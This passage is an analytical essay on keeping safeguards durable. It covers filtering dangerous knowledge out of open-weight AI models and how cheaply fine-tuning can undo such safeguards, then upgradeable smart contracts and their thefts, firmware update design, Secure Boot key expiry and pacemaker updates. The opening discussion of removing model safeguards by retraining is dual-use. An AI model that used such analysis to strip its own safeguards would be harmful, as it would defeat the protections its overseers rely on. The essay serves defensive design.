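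Filtering also hurts defenders, because a maintainer looking for a flaw in their own software needs nearly the same skill as an attacker looking for one. Casper and colleagues list this overlap among the open questions about filtering. A filter strict enough to make a model useless for attacks would probably also make it bad at programming, and few developers would publish such a model.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that removes individual words or fragments instead of whole documents, and so loses less useful material. The paper acknowledges that knowledge with both good and bad uses is hard to filter well, but still considers filtering safer than anything developers can do after pretraining. For closed models, it suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one.

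A developer of open weights could adapt this by publishing the filtered model and keeping the full one on its own servers for vetted defenders. Training two large models would be expensive, but Maiwald and colleagues describe a possible way to produce both versions in one training run. The developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, then deletes that part from the copy it publishes.

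Removing dangerous biological capability remains an unsolved problem. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers have not yet established which training material produces which abilities. A filter could remove every document that looks dangerous and still leave enough for a capable model to infer what was removed.

### A moving target

Researchers measure tamper resistance with today's methods and prices, but the weights will still be available when retraining is cheaper and AI can do more of the engineering. On this view, even a safeguard that looks expensive to break on release day has already begun to weaken.

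Suppose that breaking a safeguard costs *C* dollars today and that the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*r*ᵗ. To keep out an attacker with a budget of *B* dollars for that long, the developer needs

*C* > *B* × *r*ᵗ.

If the cost of breaking a safeguard halves every year, a safeguard that must keep out an attacker with $10,000 for five years has to cost more than $320,000 to break on release day. This rate is hypothetical, but the exact rate hardly matters because the measured costs for Deep Ignorance and the protein models are below $100.

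O'Brien and colleagues accept much of this. They write that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could almost certainly run thousands more for very little extra money. Their best reply is that computing power may not be the main obstacle, because an attacker also needs good retraining material, which cheaper chips do not provide. The organisations that made the harmless biology documents and questions used by O'Brien's team reported spending over $200,000 on them. Dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble, and fewer people would be willing to help.

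After a model is released, its developer cannot change the copies, but laboratories and databases can still restrict access to the most sensitive data. Few other safeguards for open weights can be strengthened after release. Maiwald and colleagues find some encouragement for this approach in their results, since their models did not perform well on a virus family without data from that family.

But the reply works only where the data are scarce. It fails for most protein sequences, which are already public, and for hacking, where published fixes and open-source code provide plenty of material. A dangerous dataset could also leak, which would immediately make every filtered model already downloaded easier to retrain. And O'Brien and colleagues admit that nobody knows how good the data must be for an attack to succeed, so a cheap, poor dataset might be enough.

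Filtering is therefore worth doing for biology, where it costs little, appears to leave other abilities intact and may keep working as long as the data needed to undo it are hard to get. It should begin with pretraining, because a company that discovers the problem near the end of training, as Moonshot did, can filter only the data it has not yet used. For hacking, the evidence so far suggests only that filtering can set a model's ability back by a few months' progress, which would still leave the model dangerous.

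In both fields, a filtered model still has to pass worst-case fine-tuning before release, with the best data an attacker could plausibly obtain.

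## Making a smart contract upgradeable

The developers of a smart contract can build in an upgrade path, a mechanism that lets an authorised party replace the code after release. They can then repair a flaw that every earlier check missed, whereas the developers of an open-weight model cannot add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded. But anyone who steals or abuses the power to upgrade the contract can take everything it holds.

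### How a proxy works

Nobody can edit code that is already on Ethereum, so developers usually split an upgradeable contract in two, as Ethereum's guide *Upgrading smart contracts* explains. One part, the proxy, holds the users' money and records at a fixed address. The other part, the logic contract, holds the rules. A simple savings contract would work like this:

1. The developers put a logic contract on the blockchain, with code for deposits and withdrawals.
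2. They add a proxy that stores the logic contract's address.
3. A user who wants to withdraw money sends the request to the proxy. The proxy has no withdrawal code of its own, so it runs the logic contract's code on its own records and money.
4. To change the rules, the developers put a new logic contract on the blockchain and replace the address stored in the proxy.

Users keep the same address and balances and may not notice the change. Both logic contracts still exist unchanged, but only the new one controls the money.

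Whoever can carry out step 4 therefore controls everything in the proxy, however well auditors checked the original code. The new logic contract could be a single function that pays the whole balance to a thief. Solana, another large blockchain, builds this power into the platform by giving every upgradeable program an "upgrade authority". According to the security company Neodyme, this authority has arbitrary control over deposited funds.

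### How many contracts are upgradeable, and who controls them

*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examined all 50.8 million contracts on Ethereum up to September 2022. It found that 14.2% were proxies and that 32.2% of the proxies allowed upgrades, or about 4.6% of all contracts. The other proxies forward requests to fixed code, often because this is a cheap way to make many copies of one program. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) puts the upgradeable share at 3% of 44 million contracts.

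Most upgradeable contracts have never been upgraded. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts on Ethereum and Binance's blockchain, and only about 10% had ever had their code changed. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) found upgrades in 583 of 57,118 open-source proxies, or about 1%.

These counts are a poor guide to how much money is involved, because many contracts are nearly empty copies. According to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), at least 70 of the 500 contracts that hold the most ether have an admin key, a secret key that lets its holder change, pause or drain the contract. These 70 contracts hold about 2.5 million ether in total. Some of the keys may allow only a pause. The paper's main concern is that developers rarely replace the keys,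 and it estimates that a fast quantum computer could work out all 70 in less than 15 hours. An upgrade path meant to last for decades therefore needs a way to change the key as well as the code.

Between September 2020 and July 2021, 48% of 7,470 upgradeable systems on Ethereum were each controlled by a single private key. Another 13% used known types of multi-signer wallet, and the rest used token votes or arrangements that were hard to classify.

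### What can go wrong with an upgrade

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents involving upgrades, with total losses of more than $400 million. Two incidents at the wallet maker Parity in 2017 accounted for nearly half of those losses.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone installed malicious code | 14 | Thieves took about $58 million from the lending service Radiant in October 2024 |
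| The new code contained a mistake | 12 | SafeMoon lost about $8 million after an upgrade that, among other errors, reversed a permission check |
| The new code did not fit the old records or other contracts | 7 | About $110 million in the lending service Aave was frozen for a week |
| The developers did not finish setting up the contract | 4 | Ronin Bridge lost about $12 million because a new security setting was still at zero |

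Of the 37 incidents, 23 did not require a stolen key. The upgrade mechanism adds code that can fail, and every upgrade needs its own tests, audits and proofs. *Characterizing Ethereum Upgradable Smart Contracts and Their Security Implications* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found 15 contracts without proper checks on who could upgrade them, so a stranger might have been able to take them over. Forwarding also makes each transaction slightly more expensive.

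Another drawback, according to Ethereum's guide, is that developers may take less care before release if they expect to repair mistakes later. Users also find it hard to tell what code they are trusting. Wang and colleagues found that the websites people use to inspect contracts failed to recognise more than three-quarters of the contracts whose code had changed. A contract can even be written so that these websites display the wrong logic contract.

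### One key or several

With a single admin key, developers can respond to an emergency within minutes, but anyone who steals the key can take everything. In April 2025, the payment project UPCX lost $70 million after attackers compromised a wallet that held all its upgrade permissions, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025).

The usual improvement is a multi-signature wallet, which requires, for example, three of five people to approve a change. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance that thieves get at least three is about 0.12%, less than one-fortieth of the risk with a single key. The wallet also still works if someone loses a key.

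The calculation depends on the keys being independent, and often they are not. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) examines thefts from bridges between blockchains. At Shibarium, ten of the twelve signing keys were in one cloud account. AFX Trade ran all seven of its signing computers through one management system, which attackers used to compromise five keys in July 2026. These keys approved transfers between blockchains, but keys that approve upgrades can share a weak point too. Users should ask who the signers are, where they keep their keys and what software they all use.

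### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without breaking the cryptography or stealing the signers' keys. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that was an upgradeable smart contract and required several people to sign each transaction.

The attackers compromised a developer's computer at the company that provided the wallet and altered the website through which Bybit's staff approved transactions. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed replaced the wallet's code with the attackers' own, according to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026). The new code let the attackers empty the wallet. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) notes that law enforcement attributed the theft to state-linked attackers.

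Adding more signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same altered website. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* proposes that, before signing, each signer's own system work out what the exact data would do. It also proposes that code be replaced only through a separate approval process.

That separation matters because at Bybit the same approvals could either move money or replace the code that guarded all of it. Bybit needed to make transfers quickly but had no similar need to replace its wallet's code quickly. If every code change had to be public for a day before taking effect, Bybit would have had a chance to notice the change and move the money first.

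### Letting token holders vote

Some projects let everyone who holds the project's governance token vote on upgrades, usually with one vote per token. A small group then can't upgrade the contract alone unless it owns most of the tokens. This makes upgrades slower, since a vote can take days.

Attackers can also get a malicious upgrade approved by vote. Two of the 14 malicious upgrades that Wang and colleagues found went through a vote, including one that cost Curio about $16 million in March 2024. An attacker may not have to buy the voting tokens. A flash loan lets anyone borrow a large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction, and an attacker can use that money to acquire votes briefly. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* describes systems that prevent this by giving more weight to tokens whose owners have locked them up for longer. A patient attacker with enough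 money can still win a vote under these systems, so a vote still needs a delay before its result takes effect.

### Timelocks and their dilemma

A timelock enforces a public delay between the announcement of a change to a contract and the change taking effect. During the delay, people can check that the new code matches what the signers or voters approved, and users who object can leave.

The delay has to be longer than a withdrawal takes. The time users have to react is

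time to react = delay before the change − time needed to withdraw.

*Upgradeability Is a Bug* (ConsenSys Diligence, 2019) gives the example of a contract that locks deposits for 24 hours. With a 48-hour timelock on upgrades, users have a day to notice a change and start withdrawing. UPCX delayed governance proposals by seven days and users' withdrawals by up to three, but it put no delay on the admin functions. If the seven-day delay had covered upgrades, users would have had at least four days to react.

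Many projects offer no such protection. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) examined rollups, which process transactions in batches outside Ethereum to make them cheaper. In 111 of the projects (86%), the operators could carry out an ordinary upgrade instantly, so users had no time to leave first.

A timelock delays repairs as well as thefts. Suppose a contract holds $50 million and every upgrade must wait seven days. If a thief steals the admin key and announces a hostile upgrade, users have those seven days to withdraw their money. If they withdraw a quarter of the remaining money each day, about $6.7 million will be left when the upgrade takes effect.

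Now suppose that the developers find a flaw nobody else knows about. When they announce the repair, anyone can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. The Firefox experiments with GLM-5.3 showed that AI can cheaply turn a published fix into a working attack. If attackers have a 30% chance each day of exploiting the flaw, the chance that they succeed in the seven days before the repair takes effect is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%.

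| Delay | Money still in the contract when a hostile upgrade takes effect | Chance that attackers exploit a flaw before its repair takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1 day | 75% | 30% |
| 2 days | 56% | 51% |
| 7 days | 13% | 92% |

These daily rates are invented, but at any rates a longer delay improves one column and worsens the other. Users can also leave while waiting for a repair, which reduces what attackers can steal, but they have to leave before the attackers strike. The developers could hide the new code until the last moment, but then users couldn't tell a repair from a theft, which would defeat the purpose of the delay.

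### A fast route for emergencies

Most published compromise designs keep the long delay for ordinary upgrades and add a power to act faster in emergencies. They differ in how much harm someone could do by misusing that power.

In the safest version, a small group, often called guardians, can cancel an announced upgrade but cannot make one. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) points out that a timelock by itself does not stop an unsafe change, so somebody may need the power to act during the delay. Guardians with a veto can stop a hostile upgrade even if most users are not paying attention. Anyone who steals the guardians' keys can block upgrades but can't take any money. A veto doesn't help with a flaw in the contract, but an emergency pause can, because it stops withdrawals during the seven days before the repair takes effect.

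A more powerful version lets an emergency council replace the code immediately. The project might require three of five signatures and a seven-day wait for an ordinary upgrade, but let nine of the council's twelve members make an urgent one without waiting. This solves the problem of slow repairs, but the contract cannot verify that an emergency is real, so anyone with nine of the council's keys can take everything immediately. The timelock protects users only from the five ordinary signers.

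Such councils can be useful for more than stopping attacks. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) describes a case in which an emergency group of seven reversed part of a loss by destroying hijacked tokens and issuing replacements to addresses under the project's control. The case also shows how much power seven people had over other people's assets. The paper cites a January 2026 proposal for GnosisDAO, an organisation governed by its members' votes, that would set thresholds and a scoring system for deciding when to intervene. Written criteria make misuse easier to recognise, but they don't restrain someone who has stolen the keys.

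A project that can't find enough independent signers for an emergency council should choose the veto and the pause. It will repair flaws more slowly, but someone who steals the emergency keys won't be able to use them to empty the contract.

### Limiting what may change, and for how long

Developers can also limit which changes a contract allows. ConsenSys Diligence gives the example of a contract that pays investors a fixed multiple of their money and lets its owner raise that multiple but not lower it. No investor would object to an increase, though the contract needs enough money to pay for it. Similarly, a contract can let its operators adjust a fee between 0% and 1% without giving them access to deposits.

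Some contracts divide their functions among several logic contracts, so that the people who can replace one part cannot change the others. For example, the developers could make the withdrawal code permanent and allow only the code for new features to be replaced. The permanent part must be safe whatever the replaceable part does. If the new code can alter users' balances, a thief can use it to make the permanent withdrawal code pay the wrong person.

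Dividing control among more roles also creates risk. *SoK of RWA Tokenization* (2026) covers tokens that represent assets such as bonds or property. Their issuers need to change the contracts when the law changes, for instance to update a sanctions list. Such contracts may have dozens of roles, and the paper reports that errors letting ordinary users gain special powers become disproportionately more likely as the number of roles grows.

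Developers can also publish a new contract at a new address and let users move when they choose. Nobody can then impose new rules on someone's deposit, but people who never hear about the new version stay in the old one. Li and colleagues found that exchanges still offered the tokens of many abandoned contracts.

Finally, developers can give up control over time. According to *Concentration in Governance Control Across Decentralised Finance Protocols* (2025), projects typically begin under one person or a small council and become more decentralised later. This order makes sense because a new contract is the most likely to need repairs. The developers might start with a low cap on deposits and a short delay on upgrades, lengthen the delay as they raise the cap, and eventually give up the power to upgrade.

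If the contract's code sets the date when the developers lose the power to upgrade it, users can rely on that date, but the power will expire even if someone has just found a serious flaw. An attacker who finds a flaw a month before the date might also wait to exploit it until nobody can repair it. If the developers can postpone the date, they can deal with late discoveries, but users have to trust them to give up the power eventually. One solution is to let the developers postpone the date once, for a fixed period and with public notice. They should also publish in advance what would justify a postponement.

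### What the loss figures can show

Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability Scoreboard* offers some evidence on whether keys or code are the greater danger. Immunefi runs bug bounties for blockchain projects, and its 2026 study covers losses to the end of 2025. The study separates decentralised finance (DeFi) protocols, financial services that run as smart contracts, from exchanges and other companies that hold customers' assets.

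In 2025, DeFi protocols lost $680 million, 89% of it through flaws in the protocols' logic. Failures of keys and other infrastructure accounted for 10.3%, down from 30.7% in 2022. Exchanges and other custodians lost more than $1.8 billion, including over $1.6 billion through key and infrastructure failures, mostly at Bybit. Across both groups, such failures caused roughly two-thirds of the losses.

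The balance may have shifted in 2026. Immunefi counted about $972 million in losses from 207 incidents in the first half of the year and found that the worst damage increasingly came from stolen keys, weak infrastructure and misused privileges, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). Unchained reports that Blockaid, another security company, attributed 74% of the money stolen in that period to such failures. A few large thefts can change these shares quickly. In September alone, thieves took $742.5 million, according to DefiLlama figures that Immunefi published.

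None of these categories separates upgradeable contracts from immutable ones. Immunefi files the Bybit theft under phishing, although the phishing worked by replacing code. A stolen key may have been able to move money but not change code. A mistake like SafeMoon's would normally count as a code flaw, even though an upgrade introduced it. Immunefi also leaves out most fraud by a project's own operators, the abuse that immutability is supposed to prevent.

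Loss figures also leave out thefts that upgrades prevented. In the first half of 2026, researchers reported 837 valid bugs through Immunefi. Some may have been in websites or unreleased code, but developers could repair a live contract only if they had kept a way to change or replace it. The loss figures do show that anyone who keeps an upgrade key must budget as seriously for protecting it as for auditing the code.

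### Protection from the operator or protection from the flaw

ConsenSys Diligence argues that upgradeability defeats the purpose of a smart contract. People use one when they don't trust the other party, because they can read the rules and know that nobody will change them. If the operator can replace the code, users can learn little from reading it about what will happen to their money. The auditors therefore recommend against upgradeability in most cases and suggest strict limits where a project needs it. The low rate of upgrades supports this advice, since most contracts with an upgrade path carry its risks without using it.

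The case for upgradeability is that no developer can anticipate everything. Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, recently warned that a type of cryptography used by Tornado Cash "should now be treated as insecure", according to White's *Assume it's cooked*. Tornado Cash held about $491 million, and nobody can change its contracts, so the foundation could only tell users to withdraw over the coming weeks and keep the details of the weakness secret. Users were in a race with attackers, as they are during a timelock, but no repair was coming.

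A low rate of upgrades does not refute this argument, because a repair that is rarely necessary may still save everything when it is. What matters is how the risks compare. Let *f* be the chance that a contract has a flaw that attackers would exploit if nobody could repair it, and *u* the chance that the developers would repair it first. Let *k* be the chance that someone steals or abuses the upgrade power, and *b* the chance that an upgrade introduces a new exploitable flaw. Roughly speaking, upgradeability makes theft less likely if

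*f* × *u* > *k* + *b*.

For a complex contract, *f* might be 20% and *u* 50%, so upgrades would prevent a theft in 10% of cases. That benefit would justify the risk from well-protected keys, but perhaps not the risk from a single key on one person's laptop. For a small contract with proven properties, *f* might be 1%, so even perfect repairs could prevent a theft in only 1% of cases. These numbers are guesses, but a team has no good basis for choosing either design unless it can justify its own estimates.

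Better attackers raise *f* for any contract that still has flaws, which strengthens the case for upgrades. They also lower *u*, because developers have less time to find a flaw before attackers do. A team that chooses upgradeability for this reason has to keep searching its own code for flaws with each new generation of models, for as long as the contract holds money.

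## Keeping firmware updatable for decades

Developers disagree much less about whether connected devices need firmware updates than about whether smart contracts should have an upgrade path. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, calls a secure update mechanism "a fundamental requirement for fixing vulnerabilities". The difficulty is keeping the mechanism working for twenty years, during which its keys may leak, its algorithms may weaken, and a bad update can destroy the device.

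### From the root key to the recovery route

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193), from the US standards agency NIST, covers protecting firmware against unauthorised changes, detecting any that happen anyway, and recovering from them. The IETF's Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) working group deals with how to package updates for small devices. The maker of an electricity meter could combine the two.

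The factory first stores a public key permanently in the meter's hardware, either in the boot ROM or in one-time fuses. The maker keeps the matching private key. To save space, many chips store only a hash of the public key, a 32-byte fingerprint that would change completely if anyone altered the key. Each update can then include the full key.

The maker signs every new image (a complete copy of the firmware) along with a manifest that describes it. The manifest lists what the code is, where to find it and which devices it is for (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026, *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format*). Without the list of devices, an attacker could send a meter a genuine, validly signed image for a different model. Because the signature protects the image and manifest themselves, they can travel over any network or on an engineer's laptop, which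 helps when a meter's original mobile network has closed. In July 2026 the manifest format was still in the publication queue, according to the IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)*, so makers who use it are building on a draft.

The meter checks signatures when it installs something and each time it starts. The boot ROM checks the next piece of code, which checks the one after it. Checking only at installation would miss anything an intruder later changed in memory.

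Old firmware images with known flaws still have valid signatures, so a valid signature doesn't make an image safe. In 2023, researchers described BlackLotus, malware that got past the start-up checks of fully updated Windows PCs by supplying an old boot program. Microsoft had signed that program and later fixed its flaw, but had not yet added the old version to the list of forbidden software. To prevent this kind of attack, the meter stores a counter with the lowest version number it will accept.

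The meter also needs room to store a new firmware image without erasing the one it is running. Arm's *Programming model* for firmware updates describes an active location and a second one, which holds either an image in preparation or an older image for recovery. If the new image fails, the meter goes back to the old one. Keeping two images takes roughly twice the storage of keeping one.

Both copies can still fail together, so the last element is a recovery route. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* suggests a limited version of the firmware that only starts a fresh update, and says that only authorised people should be able to trigger it. For a meter, this might mean sending an engineer with a cable, which is expensive but cheaper than replacing the meter.

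### When to raise the version counter

The counter can prevent the spare copy from running. Suppose a meter on version 7 installs version 8 and immediately raises its counter to 8. If version 8 then fails to start, the meter will reject version 7 as too old and have nothing left to run.

A safer meter starts version 8 on trial while the counter still stands at 7. A timer restarts the meter with version 7 unless the new version passes a set of tests within, say, ten minutes. The meter raises the counter only after version 8 passes. The tests should include contacting the update server, because if a version measures electricity correctly but can't receive version 9, the maker can't repair the meter remotely.

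Once the counter reaches 8, the old image in the second location can no longer serve as a fallback. The maker can have the meter copy version 8 there too. The maker can also raise the counter only for updates that fix a serious flaw, so that a routine update leaves the previous version usable. This second policy also saves fuses on chips that burn one each time the counter rises. With 32 fuses, a meter can raise its counter once every seven and a half months for twenty years.

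MITRE also warns that an attacker who can falsely raise the counter could make the device reject all existing firmware, and it advises designers to consider carefully whether rollback protection suits their product. For a meter, it probably does, because a meter that accepts old versions gains little from its updates. But only code that has passed the start-up check should be able to change the counter.

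### Why the root of trust ages

A device's root of trust is the key and code that it accepts without checking them against anything else. The manufacturer can use the root to replace all the software above it, but the root itself does not change after the device leaves the factory.

Progress in cryptanalysis might one day let attackers forge the maker's signature. The private key could also leak, and that risk accumulates over time. If the chance of a leak were 0.5% a year, for example, it would be about 10% over twenty years. In 2023, criminals published files stolen from the computer maker MSI. According to the security company Binarly, these included private keys used for the earliest start-up check on more than 100 MSI products. The computers hold a fixed fingerprint of the matching public key, so MSI could not replace the key.

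A manufacturer can prepare for a leaked signing key by permanently storing the fingerprints of several keys in each device at the factory, with a fuse to disable each key. It signs updates with the first key and keeps the others offline, in different places. If the first key leaks, the manufacturer sends an update, signed with the second, that burns the first key's fuse. The device has to require a reserve key's signature before burning any fuse, or the thief could use the stolen key to disable the reserves first.

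The maker can also use the root key only to sign other keys, then sign updates with those keys and replace them from time to time. Windows PCs use this kind of hierarchy, and Microsoft had to replace a large part of it in 2026.

### The expiry of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Secure Boot, which dates from 2011, checks the signature of software that runs before Windows loads. It relies on certificates in the PC's firmware, each containing a public key, its purpose and an expiry date. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025) describes a hierarchy headed by the platform key, which usually belongs to the PC's maker. The platform key controls the key enrollment keys (KEKs), one of which is Microsoft's. Whoever holds a KEK can change the list of signers whose software may start (the DB) and the list of software that may not (the DBX).

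All Windows PCs used to carry the same Microsoft certificates, and those have now expired.

| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | Purpose | Replacement from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | June 24 | Signs changes to both lists | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | June 27 | Signs other companies' boot programs and the firmware of add-on cards | Two certificates, one for each purpose |
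| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | October 19 | Signs the program that starts Windows | Windows UEFI CA |

No PC stopped working on these dates. A Microsoft engineer explained on Microsoft's discussion site that PC firmware ignores expiry dates, so the old certificates still let a machine start. Expiry does affect Microsoft, which no longer signs new software with the old keys. Ignoring the dates in firmware was sensible, since a strict check could have disabled a huge number of PCs overnight. But it also means that expiry doesn't protect anyone if the 2011 keys are stolen, because PCs that trust those keys will continue to do so.

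Most supported PCs get the new certificates through Windows Update, and almost all PCs that shipped in 2025 already had them, according to Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026). Microsoft expected "a fraction of devices" to need new firmware from their makers before the certificates could be installed. There are more than a billion Windows machines, so even 1% would be over ten million.

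Unsupported versions of Windows, including Windows 10 without extended support, don't get the certificates. PCs with Secure Boot switched off don't get them either, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025).

Other PCs need their maker's help to complete the update. Microsoft can add the new signers to the DB by itself, because it signed that change with the 2011 KEK. But only the maker can authorise changes at the root, as Microsoft (2026) tells the owners of blocked PCs, and the maker may have ended support or be unable to supply suitable firmware. Such a PC might get only the new DB signers, so it could run new versions of the program that starts Windows but would reject new additions to the list of forbidden software.

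Dell does not update the firmware of models whose service life ended before 2026, according to its *Secure Boot Transition FAQ*. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reports a complaint that an administrator made at a public question session in July. The administrator said HP had quietly dropped some older models from its supported list after finding that their firmware memory was too small for the new certificates. HP did not reply. If the complaint is accurate, a few more kilobytes of memory would have let those machines renew their keys. Newer machines had trouble as well. In July, Microsoft's *Known issues and resolutions for Secure Boot certificates updates* (2026) listed an unsolved problem with some virtual machines on Microsoft's own cloud.

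A PC without the new Secure Boot certificates still starts, runs its programs and installs ordinary Windows updates. Secure Boot still blocks the threats it already blocked. But the PC can't receive new versions of the program that starts Windows, new entries on Secure Boot's forbidden list or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the start-up process, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). An attacker usually needs administrator rights or physical access to exploit such a flaw, so the loss of protection is small at first, but it grows with each new flaw that Microsoft can't fix on that machine.

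Updates that Microsoft signed before June have no end date, as one of its engineers confirmed in Windows Latest's *Microsoft answers your questions as Secure Boot is set to expire* (2026). A PC that spent the summer in storage can still install them next year. Other makers should do the same, since any large population of devices includes some that are switched off or in a warehouse on the day the keys change.

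In spring 2026, HP released firmware updates that conflicted with BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption. BitLocker unlocks the disk only if measurements of the start-up process match those it recorded earlier. Otherwise, the user must enter a recovery key. Affected computers required the key at every restart, even after the owner had entered it correctly. The fault could also stop the new certificates from installing, according to Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026).

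At the July session, an administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops reported that the loops persisted on the latest firmware. Returning to the previous version fixed a test machine, but doing so on thousands of laptops would have been very disruptive. Another administrator had about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new signers but not the new KEK. The technology writer Ed Tittel tried to update a small group of PCs in the spring and eventually replaced the motherboard of one. People with working PCs have little reason to attend such a session, so these reports can't show how common the failures were. Microsoft did pause the rollout on some combinations of hardware and firmware.

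A firmware reset could also undo a successful update. PC firmware keeps an active set of certificates and a factory-default set, and Windows updates only the active one. After a reset, the PC may go back to a set without the new Windows certificate and fail to start Windows. The owner then needs a USB stick with a recovery program. Whenever a maker changes the active certificates, it also has to update the default set, which on many PCs takes a separate firmware update.

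The new certificates last until 2038, according to Dell. A meter installed today and designed to last twenty years would outlive them by eight. PCs use another set of Microsoft certificates to check that they have reached a genuine Windows Update server, and these expire in May and June 2027. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* warns that PCs on unsupported versions of Windows will then lose access to the service. Supported PCs that have missed the relevant update will also lose access until someone installs it by another route. A device therefore needs a way to accept a signed package even when it no longer recognises the server.

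### Choosing a signature that lasts twenty years

Most of today's devices run firmware signed with RSA or elliptic-curve methods, which a large quantum computer would break. Newer alternatives such as ML-DSA rely on lattice mathematics, but recent AI discoveries have somewhat lowered confidence in it. Hash-based signatures make fewer assumptions. They depend on a hash function being easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.

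The simplest version can sign only one message. The maker first reduces the firmware image to a 256-bit fingerprint. For each bit, the maker has already generated two secret random numbers and published their hashes. It signs by revealing the first number if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The device hashes the revealed numbers and compares the results with the published hashes. To sign a different image, a forger would have to invert the hash to find at least one number the maker has not revealed.

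Signing twice with the same secrets would reveal more of them, so the maker can use each set only once. LMS, a standard scheme, therefore combines many one-time keys in a tree of hashes, and the device needs to store only the top of the tree. A tree of height *h* allows 2ʰ signatures and adds *h* 32-byte hashes to each. With *h* = 10, the maker gets 1,024 signatures, of which monthly updates for twenty years would use 240.

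| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Approximate hashes to check it | Number of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (ECDSA P-256) | 64 bytes | 64 bytes | Uses other arithmetic | Unlimited |
| Lattice (ML-DSA-44) | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | Mainly other arithmetic | Unlimited |
| LMS, compact setting | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | 4,400 | 1,024 |
| LMS, fast setting | 56 bytes | 2,508 bytes | 500 | 1,024 |
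| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | 2,000 | Practically unlimited |

This overhead is small for a meter. Every scheme requires hashing the image, which takes about 16,000 hash steps for one megabyte, and the slowest option in the table adds roughly a quarter to that. The largest signature is less than 1% of the image's size. On a sensor with 16 kilobytes of working memory, however, an SLH-DSA signature would fill half the memory.

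A company that signs firmware with LMS must never use the same one-time key twice, because an attacker who sees both signatures may be able to forge a third. Restoring the signing computer from a backup can cause this reuse. NIST's rules for LMS require special hardware that never exports the private key. The company then needs several such machines, each with its own share of the one-time keys, in case one fails within the twenty years. SLH-DSA is also hash-based but needs no record of used keys, so it is the better choice for a company that doubts it can keep that record reliably and can accept larger signatures.

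Hash functions can weaken too. In 2004, researchers found two inputs with the same MD5 hash, which made MD5 unsafe for ordinary signatures. Twenty years later, there was still no practical way to find an input that matched a given MD5 hash, which is closer to what a forger of hash-based signatures would need to do. This is encouraging, but MD5 is only one example.

A second signature algorithm adds protection if the device requires both signatures. Suppose each algorithm has a 10% chance of breaking within twenty years, independently of the other. The chance that an attacker can forge an update is then 1% if the device requires both signatures and 19% if it accepts either one, which is worse than the 10% for a single algorithm. However, if the device requires both, the maker can no longer issue updates after losing either key, so each key needs a reserve.

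The SUIT group's draft on algorithm profiles, listed in *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit) Internet Drafts*, describes the ability to change algorithms as essential. For a boot ROM, that means including the code for both hash-based and elliptic-curve signatures from the start. The boot ROM can reasonably use both signatures to check only a small second program, which sits in rewritable memory and checks everything else. The maker can add new algorithms to that program later. Because the program rarely changes, signing it uses up few one-time keys.

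### When the update itself does harm

In August 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a firmware update for about 465,000 Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) pacemakers in the United States. Flaws in the pacemakers could have let someone nearby change their settings by radio, draining the battery or pacing the heart wrongly. The update made the pacemakers require authorisation from any device that tried to communicate with them. Nobody had reported that the flaws had harmed a patient.

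The FDA also published how often earlier firmware updates of this kind had gone wrong. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 devices.

| Outcome | Rate | Expected number of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update; the pacemaker reloads its previous firmware | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |

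The first row shows that for every pacemaker that failed completely, more than fifty had an incomplete update and fell back on a spare copy of their old firmware. Without that copy, some or all of the pacemakers with incomplete updates would presumably have failed too.

Fourteen failures among people who may depend on the device for every heartbeat is a serious price for closing a flaw that no one was known to have exploited. Let *q* be the chance that an update disables a pacemaker and *a* the chance that, without the update, someone attacks that patient during the pacemaker's remaining life. If both events are equally harmful, the update is worthwhile when

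*a* > *q* = 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

For the whole group, that means more than 14 attacks over several years. An attacker would have had to get close to each victim, so it was not clear in 2017 that this threshold was met.

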